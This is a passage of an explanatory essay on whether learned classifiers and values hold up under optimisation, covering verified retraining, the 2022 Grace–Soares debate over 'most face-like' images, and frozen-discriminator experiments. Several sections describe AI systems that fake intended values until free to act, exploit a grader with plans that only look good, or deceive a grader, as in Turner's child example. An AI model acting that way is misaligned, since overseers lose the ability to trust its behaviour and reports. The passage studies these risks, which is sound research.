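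Yi and colleagues tested verification on images over 40 rounds of retraining. Their generator, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them, and was first trained on 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier, which is a separate network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, selected the top 10% of generated images for each digit, and the generator retrained on those. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the FID improved to 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Without a verifier, the images deteriorated badly. With verifiers trained on fewer real digits, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

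The generator improved here because the strong verifier had been trained on 120 times as many real digits, and its choices gave the generator some of that information. Yi and colleagues also proved that, for linear regression, repeated verified training converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

This can produce an early gain that later disappears. Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's value is 0.3, the first estimate is −0.5, and each round halves the distance between the estimate and the verifier's value. The estimates run −0.5, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and so on towards 0.3. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, then rises towards 0.3. A developer who stopped checking against real data after two rounds would see the improvement but miss the later rise in error.

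Making the filter stricter does not always reduce the error. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied linear regression with a verifier that measures exactly how far each generated answer is from the truth. If the filter is strict enough compared with the random variation in the answers, and enough examples survive, each round shrinks the original error by a constant factor. But a stricter filter also keeps fewer examples. When retraining updated only some of the model's weights, the error first fell as the filter tightened and then rose.

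Moderate randomness in the generated answers helped because it produced some that were better than the model's usual ones. When the model's error was large compared with that randomness, the filter mostly kept examples that the model already handled well, so there was less to learn from them. Sheen and Zhou obtained these limits even with a verifier that never misjudges an answer, which makes it more accurate than any image classifier.

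## The dispute over the most face-like image

In 2022, researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, argued about what face generators imply for teaching AI systems human values. A system might learn people's values from examples, much as a GAN learns faces from photographs, but what it learned would contain errors. The researchers disagreed about whether those errors would stay small or whether a system acting on the learned values would find the worst of them, as a search does with a frozen classifier.

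In an older version of the argument, Bill Hibbard proposed machines that learn to recognise human happiness from expressions, voices and body language, and then act to increase it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that a powerful machine of this kind would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiling faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that the machine would recognise happiness better than people do, so such faces would not fool it. The fooling images described earlier weaken this reply, because they fooled classifiers that were accurate on ordinary images.

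### Grace's argument from ordinary errors

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed gaps in the argument that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity or its future. One gap concerns Yudkowsky's claim that human value is "fragile". Her reasoning has five steps:

1. Leaving out a whole component of human values could lead to a terrible future. In Yudkowsky's example, a system that knows nothing of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.
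2. This shows that losing a component is disastrous. It does not show that small errors are.
3. Models that learn from many examples tend to make small errors. Almost none of the faces on This Person Does Not Exist, a website that shows StyleGAN images, is badly misshapen, let alone missing a nose.
4. Some error is tolerable, because people's values also differ from one another.
5. A system that learns values as well as generators learn faces could therefore be close enough.

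Grace showed eight generated faces that she had not specially selected, and all looked normal. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo, but guessed that developers could make such failures very rare if they cared to. She compared a person who forgets boredom when writing down human values from memory to a child who forgets the nose when drawing a face from memory.

She also said the errors could be larger because the training examples are finite, and because training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on others. Such a system's values could be almost anything, and the comparison with faces would no longer help.

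The third step has another weakness. A generator can leave out much of the real variety, as the GANs trained on engineering professors did, even if every image looks normal. A viewer who did not know the original proportions could not detect this from eight normal faces, or even eight thousand.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked what he meant, he granted that AI systems can work out what a face is. But if someone asks them for the most face-like thing possible, he said, the result does not look much like a human face. Commenters on Grace's essay filled in the rest of the argument:

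1. A network can learn to recognise faces well.
2. The image it scores highest still does not look human.
3. A system that pursues learned values looks for the outcome that those values score highest.
4. The outcome it chooses may therefore be as far from what people want as that image is from a face.

Soares stated only the first two steps and called this one of many objections. He did not provide the image, and a participant in the later discussion conceded that perhaps nobody there knew what it looked like. The pixel searches on AlexNet and later classifiers make the second step plausible.

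Grace's evidence and Soares's claim are compatible, because one concerns typical images and the other concerns the highest score. Suppose one image in a million is a strange error that outscores every normal face. The chance of getting such an error depends on how many images a search compares before it keeps the best:

| Images compared | Chance that the highest-scoring one is an error |
|---|---|
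| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A visitor to the website sees one random image at a time, so they would almost never see an error, even if a search could find many.

The result depends on the kind of error, though. Suppose instead that true image quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Choosing the image with the highest score then achieves, on average, about 96% of the improvement that a perfect score would, however many images the search compares. Soares's argument therefore depends on rare, large errors as well as a strong search.

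### Sampling or maximising

Several commenters rejected the third step. One asked why an AI system would maximise such a score. If a company trained a system to write business plans the way GANs learn to make faces, its mistakes should resemble those of face generators. The possibility of misusing the discriminator would be irrelevant if nobody did so.

The reply in the thread was that people avoid optimising an image against a fixed discriminator because they know it would fail, and that the argument is about that failure. This supports the second step but not the third. Developers of text-to-image models also now routinely train generators to raise the score of a frozen reward model, so the claim that nobody uses a learned score this way is out of date.

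Another commenter said that the natural meaning of "most face-like" was the face the generator is most likely to produce. The numbers in a latent code usually follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so the most likely code is all zeros. The commenter gave this code to StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 designed for smaller datasets, and got an ordinary face.

This shows that the middle of the generator's range, near zero, is harmless, but a random code of 512 numbers has a length of about 22.6 and almost never falls there. The most likely code also may not give the most likely image, because the generator can turn many codes into nearly the same image. More importantly, the test does not maximise a measure of quality. A reply compared it to writing, where the most likely essay according to a language model might be one word repeated many times, but a person who wants a very good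 essay needs to be able to recognise quality.

A third objection came from diffusion models, which draw likely images instead of looking for the highest score. Spending more computing power on them does not make a face more and more "face-like". The commenter who raised this proposed that a planning system could work the same way, by drawing plans from

$$p(\text{plan} \mid \text{good}) \propto p(\text{plan})\; p(\text{good} \mid \text{plan})$$

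The first factor on the right keeps the plan realistic, and the second is a learned classifier's estimate of whether the plan is good. If the classifier is too weak, the typical failure is a realistic picture of the wrong thing, such as a corpse when the user asked for a happy person, rather than a grotesque face. The commenter proposed continuing to improve the classifier along with the planner, and considered it a straw man to assume that the classifier never changes.

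Classifier guidance with a weight of 1 uses this formula. Raising the second factor to a higher power gradually moves the system from sampling towards maximising, so the two sides disagree partly about how high the power has to be. Another participant similarly said that guidance does push towards a high score and the prior only limits that push.

### What a planner would have to give up

The main reply to these objections was that a system needs learned values to choose between outcomes. A face generator only has to produce typical faces, which are what its user wants, but a planner has to find results that are much better than usual. The planner therefore needs a score that stays accurate under a strong search, and learning such a score is much harder than learning what typical examples look like.

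One participant argued that staying close to typical examples avoids some errors but limits what the system can do. They predicted that it would be very hard or impossible to get good faces by using a classifier to steer a diffusion model trained only on pictures without faces. By the same reasoning, a planner that stays close to what people already do could not reach a future very unlike the present, and the participant thought most good futures would look strange to people today.

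The trade-off appears in the quantilizer, a proposed kind of cautious planner that picks at random from a top-scoring share, say 1%, of the actions a person might take. This makes any particular action at most 100 times likelier, so a disastrous action that people would take one time in a million can rise to at most one in 10,000. But a brilliant plan that people would come up with one time in a billion rises to at most one in ten million, so the quantilizer will almost never find it. A comment in the discussion also pointed out that a person might plausibly try to build a machine that maximises a score without limit, so staying close to human behaviour does not rule that out.

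The defender of diffusion planning answered that a planner could also learn from its own simulations, and would then not be limited to human ideas. People, too, can easily plan unusual futures. But when a planner invents new kinds of plan, its judge has to evaluate plans unlike those it was trained on. Retraining the judge helps only if someone can supply better judgements about the new plans, which was also true of the updated reward models for images.

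### Rare failures and plans that people cannot judge

Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez discussed Grace's essay in a recorded conversation. Their opinions of its argument did not match how worried they were about AI. Fernandez thought the sections on values were the strongest part, but he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 60% to 70% or higher if people build AI with general human-level ability. Erdil thought the comparison with faces was among the weakest parts, yet he was less worried than Grace.

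Erdil's main objection was that a low average error does not limit the damage from a single error. He guessed that a million faces from the website would include one or two very unrealistic ones. A bad face does almost no harm, and the developers can use it to correct the model. But if one wrong decision could cause a catastrophe, they might not get a chance to correct the model. A system that makes a million independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

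Unlike Soares's objection, this one does not require the system to maximise anything, so it still applies to a system that only samples. Grace's guess that developers can make failures very rare is a partial answer, but developers would need to find most of the failures in tests where the consequences are limited. Erdil instead expected a system to look well behaved in training and then fail in a small share of new situations.

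Fernandez also pointed out in the conversation that people can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, but not nearly as well whether a plan will have good results. His example was a system that has to keep a diamond in a room. There are many ways the diamond could be gone but still look safe to a person. If people supply the labels, a network will learn what looks good to them, and a planner trained against that network can succeed with plans that only look good.

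One commenter objected, correctly, that people also make mistakes when recognising faces. But people agree far more about faces than about the value of a plan, so Fernandez's comparison still holds. His point is also the hardest to answer with better training because, as with the biased annotators in the earlier example, more data would not correct errors in the judgements themselves.

Some commenters thought the comparison missed the real problem. They believed an advanced AI would certainly understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it act on them. Others replied that this had not always been the claim. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that the main problem was communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no set of training examples could fully convey. If a network can learn those boundaries well, this problem is smaller than he expected. However, what the network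 has learned helps with steering only if developers can use it to train the system's goals while they can still change them.

Erdil later complained about this lack of a fixed target. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that they want to answer people who think their work will destroy the world, but have no standard argument or single text to respond to.

### The frozen-discriminator prediction

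One commenter made two testable predictions but had not tried them. They expected the image with the highest discriminator score to look at least as strange as DeepDream pictures. They also expected a GAN's generator to begin making strange, inhuman images if its training continued after the discriminator's training stopped. The commenter saw the same danger in reinforcement learning systems in which one network, the critic, scores the actions of another, the actor. Once people stop providing labels, the critic stops improving, and the actor can learn to exploit it.

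Some of this follows from the formula for an ideal discriminator, which gives an image the score $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}} + p_g)$. The score is highest for real images that the generator makes too rarely. Suppose there are only three kinds of face:

| Kind of face | Share of real images | Share of generated images | Ideal discriminator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 94% | 0.49 |
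| With glasses | 9% | 5.9% | 0.60 |
| With a hat | 1% | 0.1% | 0.91 |

If the discriminator now stays frozen, the generator gets the best score by drawing only faces with hats. Its images lose almost all their variety, but the faces can still look perfectly human. Variety can therefore collapse without any errors in the discriminator, but the predicted strangeness requires such errors. The example also shows that a discriminator's score does not measure how face-like an image is.

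Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson carried out a related experiment two years before the prediction (*Amplifying The Uncanny*, 2020). They took a StyleGAN that made realistic faces, froze its discriminator and kept training the generator, but reversed the goal, so that the generator learned to make images the discriminator classified as fake. After 500 steps, the faces had turned red, with blue patches around the eyes and oddly regular hair. By 2,000 steps, the generator produced essentially one abstract image, with barely recognisable features.

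This is weak evidence for the prediction because the goal was reversed, and even a perfect discriminator would steer a generator away from realistic faces if the goal were fake ones. The experiment does show how quickly a frozen discriminator can ruin a good generator. Each change made the discriminator's response more extreme, which led to a larger change at the next step. The distortions also depended on when Broad and colleagues froze the discriminator. An earlier version led to muddy, washed-out faces and a later one to hard, geometric features, so the features it treated as fake had changed during training.

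Broad and Grierson had previously used a frozen discriminator with its usual objective, together with features from a second network. The generator began producing a new set of images with unexpected characteristics. This result is closer to the prediction, but the second network could have caused some or all of the change.

In a third experiment, the frozen network rewarded images for looking real. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, first trained classifiers to distinguish real images from those of several finished GANs. They then froze a classifier and trained new generators to fool both it and an ordinary discriminator that kept learning. For handwritten digits, the generator's loss was

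$$L_G = -\left[\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\log D + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\log C\right]$$

where $D$ and $C$ are the probabilities that the discriminator and the frozen classifier give to "real". At $\lambda = 1$ the two count equally, and at $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$ almost all the training signal comes from the frozen network.

With weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the generator drew varied digits. At a weight of 1, the samples were all similar strokes, and the output collapsed as the weight rose further. At high weights, the generator fooled the classifier used in its training but not five held-out classifiers. For this small GAN, the result fits the prediction that a generator needs a discriminator that keeps learning. But the generator started from random weights rather than already trained, and the frozen network was not the generator's own discriminator.

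With StyleGAN2 faces, by contrast, a weight of only 0.001 was enough for the generators to learn early in training to fool the frozen classifier, and the quality of the faces did not change. A generator that fooled one ResNet-50 classifier also fooled the held-out ResNet-50 classifiers. When the classifier was a MobileNetV2, a much smaller network, this worked only about half the time. Fooling one classifier design did not guarantee fooling another.

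Pathak and Dufour trained new classifiers on the new images, and these classifiers could again tell the images from photographs. Over several rounds, the generators exchanged one set of hidden flaws for another. Both sides in the 2022 dispute had mostly looked for failure in the appearance of the face. Here, the classifiers were fooled by faces that looked normal, so a generator can exploit a classifier's errors and still produce normal-looking faces.

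The other prediction, about the image with the highest discriminator score, has less evidence. In *Discriminator Synthesis*, Porres (2021) applied the DeepDream procedure to StyleGAN2 discriminators, including some trained on faces, starting from a photograph or random noise. But he mainly strengthened the responses of intermediate layers, not the final real-or-fake score. He found that the last layers added little of interest.

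A cleaner test would start with a trained face generator, freeze its own discriminator, keep the normal training objective and add no other network. Researchers could then ask people whether the faces still look human and measure recall separately, because the faces could lose variety long before any of them looks strange. The closest result from current systems is the slow decline that Li and colleagues saw with a partly frozen discriminator.

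### Agents that do not aim for a high grade

In posts from late 2022, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, challenged the assumption that a well-designed agent should search for the plans that a grader scores highest. An agent that wants a high grade has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and it will find more of them as it becomes more capable. In Turner's example, a child who cares about whether his mother thinks he is working hard has a reason to deceive her, while a child who cares about working hard does not.

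On this view, an agent's values do not have to score every conceivable plan correctly, because an agent with good values does not want to find the plans that its values would misjudge. People seem to be an example. One commenter on Grace's essay suspected that the image that most strongly activates a person's face-detecting circuits would look bizarre too. If so, people would also fail Soares's test, but they still recognise faces well and do not go looking for that image.

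The agent Turner describes has no motive to exploit errors, but selecting the highest-rated option can still favour them, as in the molecule experiments. If the agent honestly compared ten million plans by its own values, it would tend to choose one that those values overrate, unless it also allowed for its own mistakes. Developers would also need a way to produce an agent like the first child. If they reward high grades in training, an agent like the second child will do as well as one like the first when the grades are right, and better when the grader can be fooled.
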